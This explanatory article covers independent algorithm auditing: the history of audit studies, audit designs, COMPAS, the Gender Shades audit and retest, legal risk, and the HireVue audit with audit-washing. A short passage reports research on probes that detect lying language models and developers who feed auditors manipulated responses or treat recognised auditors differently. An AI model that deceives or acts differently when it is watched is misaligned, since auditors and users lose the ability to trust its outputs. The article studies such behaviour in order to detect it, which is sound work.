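# Algorithmic auditing: independent audits of AI systems in use

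## What is an algorithm audit, and how can an outsider do one?

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an algorithm's behaviour, meant to let others hold its owner to account. Audits examine systems already in use, such as search engines, advertising networks, hiring software, and the risk scores that some American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Researchers, journalists and specialist firms have run these tests since about 2013, most often to look for discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as querying an algorithm repeatedly and inferring from its output how it works and what effects it may have.

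An auditor who works this way has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the code, the training data or the model's internals. The algorithm audit adapts a method that social scientists had already used for decades to measure discrimination by landlords and employers, whose minds they could not inspect either.

### The audit study

An audit study is a field experiment that sends out matched testers or applications differing in one trait, such as race, to detect discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which brought the method to software, traces it to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who tested for racial discrimination in housing in the 1970s. People posed as home seekers, and the researchers compared how landlords treated them. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione,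 Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method further back, to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s. Those groups had no civil rights statute to enforce, so they collected evidence of discrimination and used it to persuade. Sometimes they met afterwards with the businesses they had tested.

Later researchers mostly replaced the testers with written applications. Suppose someone suspects that employers turn away Black applicants. Comparing real Black and white applicants would settle little, because the two groups may differ in schooling, experience or the jobs they apply for. So the researcher writes résumés of equal quality, puts "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and sends them to employers at random. This spreads fair and prejudiced employers roughly evenly across the two groups, along with other differences between employers, so only the name differs systematically. If one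 name then gets more callbacks than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

In the best-known study of this kind, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback, according to *AI Auditing*, a set of 2026 university lecture slides by Head and Metaxa.

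Sending résumés has advantages over sending human testers. Two testers never differ in race alone, and a tester who knows the purpose of the study may unconsciously help to produce the expected result. But a name on a résumé can suggest social class as well as race, and résumés test only one stage of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of hiring. Only 13 of the studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

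An audit study doesn't work if the employer knows about it, so it breaks rules that most research on human beings has to follow. The subjects never consent, they waste time on applicants who do not exist, and the researcher is trying to show that they behave immorally or even illegally. Sandvig and colleagues explain that this is tolerated because of the Belmont Report, the basic statement of American research ethics. It has researchers weigh risks against benefits, which allows them to waive consent when the knowledge matters enough. Telling the subjects afterwards may not be kinder. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) points out that learning they rejected a minority candidate may cause employers distress or legal trouble. The same paper notes that courts have found classic audit studies lawful.

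The tolerance has limits, though. In 2001 a Columbia business professor sent New York restaurants made-up complaints of food poisoning to study customer service. The dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

### From landlords to platforms

Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, with Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort of the University of Illinois, proposed in 2014 to audit internet platforms such as Google, YouTube and Netflix in the same spirit. Their opening example was SABRE, a reservation system owned by American Airlines on which travel agents could book many airlines' flights. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and adjusted the ranking to favour American's own. When Congress asked about this, the company's president said the advantage was the reason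 for building the system. In 1984 the regulator ordered operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

SABRE's bias became crude enough for travel agents and rivals to notice. A subtler bias might go unnoticed, because a ranking can favor its owner and still be fairly useful to its users. A single odd result also proves little on a site that tailors its pages to each visitor. Auditors therefore need to run many tests and use some statistics.

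Sandvig and colleagues expected the housing audit method to change in two ways when applied to algorithms. First, an algorithm audit would nearly always concern one named company, whereas a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across a city or country, and no individual landlord mattered much to the result. Google's share of searches reached 98% in some countries, so a study of search engines there would effectively be a study of Google, and each platform needs its own testing software. Second, and as a result, companies would resist. A company with lawyers will fight an audit if it knows it is the only target, especially if it has something to hide. They thought the work would come to resemble investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry more than a survey.

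### The five designs

In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm's code, which the platform has disclosed willingly or under compulsion. Disclosure was the remedy for SABRE and is the obvious thing to ask for, but companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers game the algorithm. Reddit made most of its code public but kept one part of its voting system secret to prevent such gaming. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale suggested letting trusted experts examine the code in confidence, which would keep it out of spammers' hands.

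Sandvig and colleagues still expected to learn little from reading the code. No programmer writes a line such as "if the applicant is not white, discriminate". A large platform's algorithm is the work of many engineers, and what it does depends on the data it processes, often personal data about each user. Even the output of a plain regression equation with a great many variables is nearly impossible to predict without values for each of them. Harmful behaviour may therefore appear only when code and data are combined. Reddit's ranking code was public, yet expert programmers disagreed publicly about what it did, and the people investigating it resorted to feeding it data and watching the result, which is close to an audit study.

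In a noninvasive user audit, researchers collect information from a platform's users without interacting with the platform itself. Users describe what they did and saw online or, better, share their searches and the results. Researchers can find patterns this way, such as poorer users seeing worse results, but cannot easily explain them, because nothing was assigned at random and poorer users may search for different things. The sample has to include enough people from each group of interest, which is expensive. Memory is also unreliable, and few people will share their medical or financial browsing. Software that records pages automatically at least removes the memory problem. The Markup, a news organisation, later had a panel of volunteers install a custom browser that tracked what Facebook and YouTube showed them.

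In a scraping audit, the researcher writes a program that sends the platform many requests and stores the replies, without pretending to be a normal user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did roughly this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. The method suits publicly available information. It involves no random assignment, so causes remain uncertain. It also often violates the site's terms of service.

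The sock puppet audit most closely resembles the résumé experiment. Programs pose as users, typically through false accounts that differ in only one trait, and the researcher compares how the platform responds to each. Because the researcher controls the trait, a difference in treatment suggests that the trait caused it. Researchers can also give the accounts traits that real people hesitate to discuss, such as poverty or being HIV-positive. But the method feeds the platform false data. Too many false accounts might disturb the behaviour under study, and the company can claim that the accounts harmed it. Sandvig and colleagues thought the legal danger made the design unworkable in many important cases.

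Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, in which the testers are real people rather than programs. Researchers recruit a large number of people, either as volunteers or through a paid marketplace for small online tasks such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and tell each one what to do on the platform. A crowd can produce far more data than a few hired research assistants. Because the researchers decide who does what, they keep much of the control that a survey of users lacks. Real people using accounts in the ordinary way were also unlikely to break rules against bots. Sandvig and colleagues conceded that it looks absurd to forbid programs that act like people while allowing researchers to pay people to act like programs.

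Some crowdsourced audits need no deception. People in different countries can run the same search from their real locations and save the results. If testers assume false identities, false data is again a problem. Crowdsourced audits are also expensive unless the testers are volunteers.

### Two early audits

For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names of real people on two websites. On Reuters.com, one company's ads contained the word "arrest" 60% of the time for names given mostly to Black babies and 48% of the time for names given mostly to white babies. The difference was too large to attribute to chance, but Sweeney could not tell whether it came from the advertiser's choice of texts, from Google's system for delivering them, or from users clicking more often on "arrest" ads when the name sounded Black.

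Three years later, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American newsroom ProPublica, examined a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica used a public-records request to obtain the scores the tool had given defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked them against whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Yet such a rating was correct about equally often for both groups (63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants).

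Equivant, the tool's maker, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that these error rates ignore a difference in how often the two groups reoffend. ProPublica's own figures imply rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When these rates differ, a score whose warnings are equally reliable for both groups will usually raise more false alarms in the group with the higher rate. So the finding of bias depends on whether a court should want equally reliable warnings or equal error rates, and more measurement cannot settle that. Sandvig and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, since financial auditors have agreed standards to compare a company with, but nobody had written any for algorithms.

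ProPublica's method also fits none of the five designs, because its reporters sent nothing to the tool and questioned none of its users. They used public records instead, and picked Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. Auditors can request records from public agencies this way, but rarely from a private platform.

### The legal risk

In her acknowledgements, Sweeney thanks Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats". Auditors who scraped websites or used sock puppets could also face criminal charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Websites commonly forbid false accounts and automated downloading in their terms of service. If breaking those terms counts as unauthorized access, a company can make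 an audit of its own site a crime by forbidding the audit's methods in its terms. One of the 2014 paper's four authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Some scholarly associations told researchers to obey terms of service regardless of the law, so results obtained by breaking them could be unpublishable. The 2014 paper therefore called for exceptions to the Act for audits in the public interest.

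In June 2016 Sandvig and Karahalios joined with two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, and a nonprofit journalism group to sue the US government. By 2018 the court had dismissed everything except Wilson and Mislove's claim that the Act, applied to their research, violated their freedom of speech. Wilson and Mislove planned a sock puppet audit of hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster. They would create profiles for invented job seekers, post invented jobs, and check whether race, gender or age changed a candidate's place in the ranking. To limit the effect on real users, they would label each profile and posting as fictitious.

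In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided on 27 March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Access is "without authorization" only when someone gets around a barrier that checks who the user is, such as a password restriction. He reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give poor warning of criminal liability, and that enforcing them through criminal law would risk turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

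The researchers learned that their plan was legal under the Act, but they did not get the constitutional ruling they had asked for. Because the plan was not a crime, the judge had no free-speech question left to decide and dismissed the case as moot. The ruling left open whether a platform could sue over a breach of its terms. It also did not bind courts elsewhere in the country, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020).

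### Who does the auditing

Wilson and Mislove were planning a third-party audit, which is done by an outsider who has no contract with the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own system, and in a second-party audit, it hires a contractor to do so. The best-known third-party audit is Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of face-analysis software.

These arrangements correspond to two meanings of "audit". In social science, an audit is an experiment on a target that has not agreed to it, and the researcher chooses the question. In accounting, it is an inspection that a company commissions, and the auditor checks records that the company provides. Sandvig and colleagues knew they were stretching the word, and some of their designs, especially the code audit, are closer to the accounting sense. The meaning has since broadened further, and Vecchione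 and colleagues observe that people now apply the word to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, whether or not the study is an experiment or concerns discrimination.

The confusion matters in practice because the two arrangements give auditors different freedom and access. An outsider can freely ask awkward questions but usually sees only the system's outputs, while a hired auditor may see much more but has to work on the company's terms.

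### How much access does an auditor need?

Companies resist opening their models to auditors, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure what such access is worth, and whether more data or more computing power can make up for its absence. In place of a human auditor they used a "probe", a neural network that they trained to answer an audit question about another model. They then varied three things:

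- **Access:** how far into the model the probe could see, from the final answer alone, through the numerical score behind it, to the hidden layers where the model does its intermediate calculations.
- **Data:** how many queries and responses the probe had to work with.
- **Computing power:** how many adjustable parameters the probe itself had.

They trained probes at each combination 64 times, with different random starting points, and compared the results on three tasks.

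The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average for another. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Deeper access to the model made little difference, reducing the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them can estimate it without seeing inside the model.

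Manipulated evidence was harder to detect. In this test, a dishonest developer receives a query and reports the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer while still looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from manipulated responses. A probe that saw only the final answers stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Revealing the model's underlying score added 0.08 on average, also revealing the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. With access to all of these, the average probe still reached only about 0.7.

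Both tests used small, five-input classifiers that the researchers had trained on synthetic data for the study. They show how the three resources can trade off, but their exact figures should not be applied to a commercial hiring tool. The manipulation result suggests an advantage of the covert designs of 2014. A developer can prepare special answers for an auditor it recognizes, but it would have to deceive every user if it could not tell the sock puppets from the customers.

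The third task was to detect whether a given reply was a lie, using four real, openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access mattered most here too. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 example conversations gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 conversations without it. The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lie, extra access made the probe worse, possibly because it had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for auditors should specify access, data and computing power together, for each purpose of an audit.

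## Did publishing Gender Shades change the products it tested?

All three companies that Gender Shades tested released new versions of their software within seven months of hearing the results, and the new versions made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. The audit probably contributed to the improvement, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody had taken an earlier measurement of the companies it left out for comparison.

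### What the audit tested

The study began when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, ran her TED speaker photo through face-analysis software from several leading companies. Some programs found no face in it and others labelled the face male, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page. One photograph is weak evidence, so Buolamwini built a larger test with Timnit Gebru, who was at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared. Microsoft was one of the companies they tested, but it did not commission the study.

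Gender Shades tested gender classification software, which takes a picture of a face and returns "male" or "female". This differs from face recognition, which tries to identify the person.

Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned people. In one US government collection, IJB-A, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore assembled the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures whose photographs are freely available, and these six parliaments had unusually many women.

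Gender Shades sorted its portraits by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six points and which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. A dermatologist assigned the final labels, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is crude here, since three of its six types can describe people usually seen as white. The study used only two gender labels because the software it tested offered only two.

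In April and May 2017, Gender Shades ran the portraits through classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The audit had only black-box access, the same as any software developer who used these services. It avoided most of the legal risk of sock puppet audits because it used the services for their intended purpose, classifying photographs.

Gender Shades then calculated the subgroup error rate, the share of wrong results within one group. For darker-skinned women it was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For lighter-skinned men it was 0.0%, 0.8% and 0.3%, respectively.

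### How an average hides the worst group

None of the three companies had published accuracy figures for its classifier on existing benchmarks. If Microsoft had published a single figure for these portraits, it would have looked respectable:

| Group | Share of portraits | Error rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 4.4 points |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 points |
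| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 0.4 points |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Everyone | 100% | about 6.3% | 6.3 points |

The classifier misclassified 6.3% of all the portraits, but about one in five portraits of darker-skinned women. A customer who knew only the overall rate would not suspect this gap. Darker-skinned women appear in about a fifth of the portraits and account for about 70% of the mistakes.

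The average also depends on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. With that mix, Microsoft's same four error rates would average about 2.2%, almost two-thirds lower than its published error, without any change to its software.

### Could the photographs explain the gap?

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose, and software may fail on a poor photograph regardless of the sitter's skin colour. To check for this effect, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the 437 South African portraits, which had the most consistent lighting and pose and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people.

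The gap remained among the South Africans alone. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of these women and IBM 33.1%. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, and fewer than 30 of those were women, so the error rates for lighter-skinned people are imprecise. But differences between countries' photographs cannot account for most of the gap.

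Skin colour may not be the whole cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the photographs the companies used to train their software.

### Telling the companies

Buolamwini and Gebru notified the companies before publishing, much as security researchers usually warn a program's maker privately about a flaw and allow time for a repair. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them. A *New York Times* article named the companies on 9 February 2018, and two weeks later Buolamwini presented the study at a conference, together with updated results from IBM.

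In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini examined what happened after Gender Shades came out. They thought it important that the audit had named several competitors at once. Earlier audits had often kept the companies anonymous, which spared them embarrassment, or had picked a single target. When an audit names three rivals, any one that fails to improve risks looking worse than the other two.

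IBM was the quickest to respond. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, told the Associated Press that he answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away" (republished by Insurance Journal as *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath*, 2019). IBM later released a database of a million images meant to better represent the diversity of human faces, but it took the photographs from the sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

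Like IBM, Microsoft cited Gender Shades when it announced improvements. Megvii responded least, although Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources and could have missed statements in Chinese.

### The retest

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three companies' current software. They added Amazon's Rekognition service and software from Kairos, a small face recognition firm, to the audit.

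| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | not measured | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Errors on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 percentage points (IBM) and 30.4 (Face++). Darker-skinned women were still the worst-served group at every company.

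IBM reported a much lower figure, 3.46%, from its own reconstruction of the test. It counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. In 2017 IBM's software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so IBM's rule probably excluded more photographs of them than of any other group, especially the photographs that were hardest to classify.

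The second test used the same pictures as the first. As Buolamwini pointed out, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, the improvement therefore rules out physics as the core of the problem. Darker skin can come out underexposed in photographs, but these pictures held enough information for the products to do better.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

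The retest compared three companies that the audit had named with two that it had not, Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had run their software on the portraits in 2017, so their errors may have been falling from a higher level just as fast as those of the named companies. Raji and Buolamwini accept that their data cannot show how quickly Amazon and Kairos were improving.

Actionable Auditing picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the two companies were not a random sample. Kairos knew about the problem and its founder had written about it, yet its software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps a company has to be named before it acts, or perhaps a small firm needs longer to retrain its software than Microsoft does. With only three companies that Gender Shades named and two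 that it didn't, there is no way to tell.

The named companies also had enough information to recreate the test. Buolamwini and Gebru had not yet shared the portraits with anyone, but their paper described the collection well enough for others to rebuild it, as IBM did. A company could therefore have tuned its software to the parliamentarians in the test without improving it much for other people. Raji and Buolamwini raise this possibility and propose a retest on a different set of faces with a similar balance.

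The pattern of improvement is weak evidence that the audit caused it. Errors fell most for the group the audit had highlighted and hardly at all for lighter-skinned men, but any general improvement in the software would have produced much the same pattern, because there were almost no errors on lighter-skinned men to begin with.

The timing and the companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Companies update their software for many reasons, and 66 days is short enough that IBM may have started work before it heard from Buolamwini. Companies also benefit from appearing responsive to critics. Still, IBM and Microsoft cited the study when they announced their updates, and the updates greatly reduced the fault it had described. The audit probably at least made those two companies treat the problem as more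 urgent. The case for Face++ is weaker because it rests on timing alone.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the retest when it became public in January 2019. It argued that gender classification and face recognition are separate technologies, so a test of one cannot measure the accuracy of the other. It also complained that Raji and Buolamwini had not tested the latest version of its software and had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for police work.

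Amazon had already used the threshold argument against the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In 2018 the ACLU compared photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them. Nearly 40% of the false matches involved people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Ferreira and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, reply that a company cannot leave accuracy entirely to its customers if its product makes serious errors under default settings or in common use. The point about versions is fair but minor, since an audit can only test the software on sale at the time, which is also what customers are using.

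Buolamwini answered the main objection by arguing that a company whose gender classifier is biased probably has similar trouble in its other face products. Later that year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. When these algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. These results support Buolamwini's argument about the industry in general, but they are weaker evidence about Amazon. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) points out that NIST tests code that companies submit and does not test cloud services such as Amazon's Rekognition.

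If gender classification and face recognition are separate technologies, as Amazon argued, the better gender classifiers that followed Gender Shades may do nothing for face recognition, where mistakes can be much more serious. Robert Williams was arrested in front of his family after a face recognition system misidentified him. Raji and Buolamwini warn against assuming that an improvement on one task carries over to another.

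### What the companies did later

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police use of its face recognition products for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its own until a federal law regulated the technology. By then, Gender Shades had given campaigners evidence for their case. Shareholders cited it when they asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. But the protests were the immediate trigger for the companies' decisions, and no one can say what they would have done without the audit.

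In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification too, along with software that claims to infer age or emotional state, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Accuracy on the benchmark is unlikely to have been the reason, since Microsoft's error rate for the worst-served group had already fallen to 1.5% four years earlier. By then the debate had shifted to whether software should guess anyone's gender at all. Google had removed gender labels from its image service in February 2020, saying that gender can't be reliably inferred from appearance. Amazon and Face++ still classify faces as male or female, according to Ferreira and Valença's review of the companies' documentation.

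Gender Shades is now difficult to repeat exactly. IBM and Microsoft have withdrawn the products, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the portraits because European privacy law protects many of them.

The closest recent test is by Knott and colleagues, who examined face matching at five cloud services, including Amazon and Face++. They used recent news and web photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes. Face++ was markedly less accurate than Amazon overall. Amazon made noticeably more errors on Asian women than on other groups among the celebrities, but the pattern was different among the athletes. Because the pattern changed with the photographs, Knott and colleagues think it prudent to attribute much of the apparent bias to the test data. They also had only ten celebrities in each demographic group. Their results therefore cannot show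 whether the 2018 improvements lasted, at Face++ or anywhere else.

### Have other audits had such effects?

Most audits have not changed the products they tested, as far as anyone can tell. In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022 and looked at the work of journalists, campaigners, law firms and others. They found that only some audits led to any accountability, even under a generous definition of impact that included press coverage of a neglected harm.

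One reason is that many academic auditors do not ask for changes. Among the papers that audited a particular product, model or algorithm, few demanded a specific change, and about a third mentioned bias in their abstracts but only 14% mentioned accountability. The academic audits with the most visible results tended to name their targets publicly and then be taken up by reporters, activists or regulators.

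This fits what happened with Gender Shades, but it is not independent confirmation. Raji is an author of both the survey and the retest, and the survey treats Gender Shades as a leading example. The survey also does not compare audits that named a company with similar audits that did not. Reporters may prefer audits with shocking results, and those results might have forced a change anyway. More recent work has not supplied the missing evidence. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, still cites the 2018 retest as its evidence that public audits can bring about change.

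Outside scrutiny has had other successes. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used collection of training pictures, withdrew it after an academic audit, and Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrity faces after an investigation by the *Financial Times*. In Britain, the legal non-profit Foxglove helped overturn an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams and halt another that sorted visa applications. Foxglove used legal challenges as well as publicity, so its results are weak evidence of what publicity can do alone.

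Publicity was not enough to change COMPAS, whose maker replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure of fairness. The companies audited in Gender Shades could not make that argument, because classifying a woman as a man is clearly an error. They also sacrificed little by fixing it, since their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the same time.

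## What does an audit show when the audited company sets the terms?

An audit on the company's terms can find real faults and lead to fixes, but outsiders often cannot tell how much it covered. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own question and published the answer. A company that commissions an audit, by contrast, can influence which system the auditor examines, which questions are in scope and who can read the result.

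### From a book to an audit firm

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked for a hedge fund and then in advertising technology, warned in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that scoring systems were harming people who had no way to challenge them. She restated the argument in an interview for the Super Data Science Podcast, *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O’Neil* (2026). She said that a system is dangerous when it works in secret, when nobody in particular has to check it or answer for its mistakes, and when people cannot avoid it, and that its complexity hardly matters.

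The example from the book that frightened her most is the use of reoffending scores, like those from COMPAS, in sentencing. Some of these scores are just the total points from a questionnaire. But defendants cannot opt out, and may spend longer in prison because of a crime they may never commit.

In October 2016 O'Neil founded O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). She expected companies to worry that their hiring software broke anti-discrimination law, and to pay her to find out before a regulator or a plaintiff did. She also wanted auditing to have better standards than the credit ratings she had seen in finance. Top ratings for mortgage securities had helped inflate the housing bubble.

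O'Neil found companies less worried than she had expected. She told The Markup, for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, that she most often lost work because lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability". They did not want their client to become "the next cigarette company". A company that has never tested its software can say it knew of no bias, but it loses that defence if an auditor finds a bias it cannot fix.

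### The HireVue audit

HireVue was one company that did hire ORCAA. It sells video interviewing software to employers such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs, and for some of them its algorithms also score the candidates. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that this scoring was unfair and deceptive. HireVue denied doing anything illegal, according to *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021).

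ORCAA carried out the audit in April and May 2020. It covered one use of one product, a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. Candidates answered interview questions on camera and played psychometric games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

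ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process "an extended conversation". The auditors interviewed HireVue's own teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations that spoke for minority and neuro-atypical candidates, asking them, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" They placed the answers on a grid of stakeholders and concerns, called an Ethical Matrix, and worked out with HireVue which concerns could make the product fail. HireVue then drew up a list of tasks for each of these concerns. ORCAA read the company's documentation on how it built and tested its models, but did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup.

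Bias in the scores was the main concern. HireVue already checked for it using the impact ratio, which is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances, divided by the highest share for any group. If the tool advances 75% of men and 70% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also concluded that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but this does not show that high scorers do the job better.

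The audit did find a problem that HireVue had missed. The software sent about 5% of videos to a human scorer because they contained too little to analyse, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. It is unclear whether this helped the candidates. HireVue had started sending such videos to humans because scoring thin answers automatically might put some groups at a disadvantage, and ORCAA gives no figures on how candidates fared after the change.

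Other work was unfinished. HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. It had also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment partway through.

ORCAA acknowledged that its audit was not comprehensive, that it left out the assessments HireVue designs for individual clients, and that it relied on the company's word that HireVue had made the repairs. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, and warned that this one was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

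On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release. It quoted the "work as advertised" sentence and described the audited product as "a representative use case". VentureBeat reported that anyone who wanted to compare the press release with the eight-page report first had to sign a legal agreement.

Several publications accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors algorithms for bias, told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing. HireVue replied that it had made the report available and that its press release had named the specific use. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access, and that the chosen assessment overlapped substantially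 with the ones most candidates take.

HireVue is right that the release named the use. But "representative" is close to the opposite of what its auditor had written, and the release mentioned none of the audit's other limits. Zuloaga may be right about the overlap, but readers had only the company's word for it. O'Neil told The Markup she could not comment.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing, means using a weak or narrow audit to claim that a system is sound or lawful. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Tréhu argue that a bad audit can be worse than none, because it gives the company an excuse for the harm the audit was supposed to prevent. One of their examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the Federal Trade Commission. It implied perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google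 during the same period in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such an assessment measures a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

Goodman and Tréhu say that any system of audits has to settle four questions:

- Who conducts the audit, and how qualified and independent are they?
- What do they examine, and at what stage of the system's life?
- Why are they doing it: to check compliance with a particular law, for instance, or to confirm the company's own claims?
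- How do they do it, and by whose standards?

ORCAA's report is fairly clear on the first three. The fourth is harder because there were, as ORCAA wrote, "few hard and fast rules" for fairness beyond the four-fifths rule. Readers therefore had little to measure "work as advertised" against.

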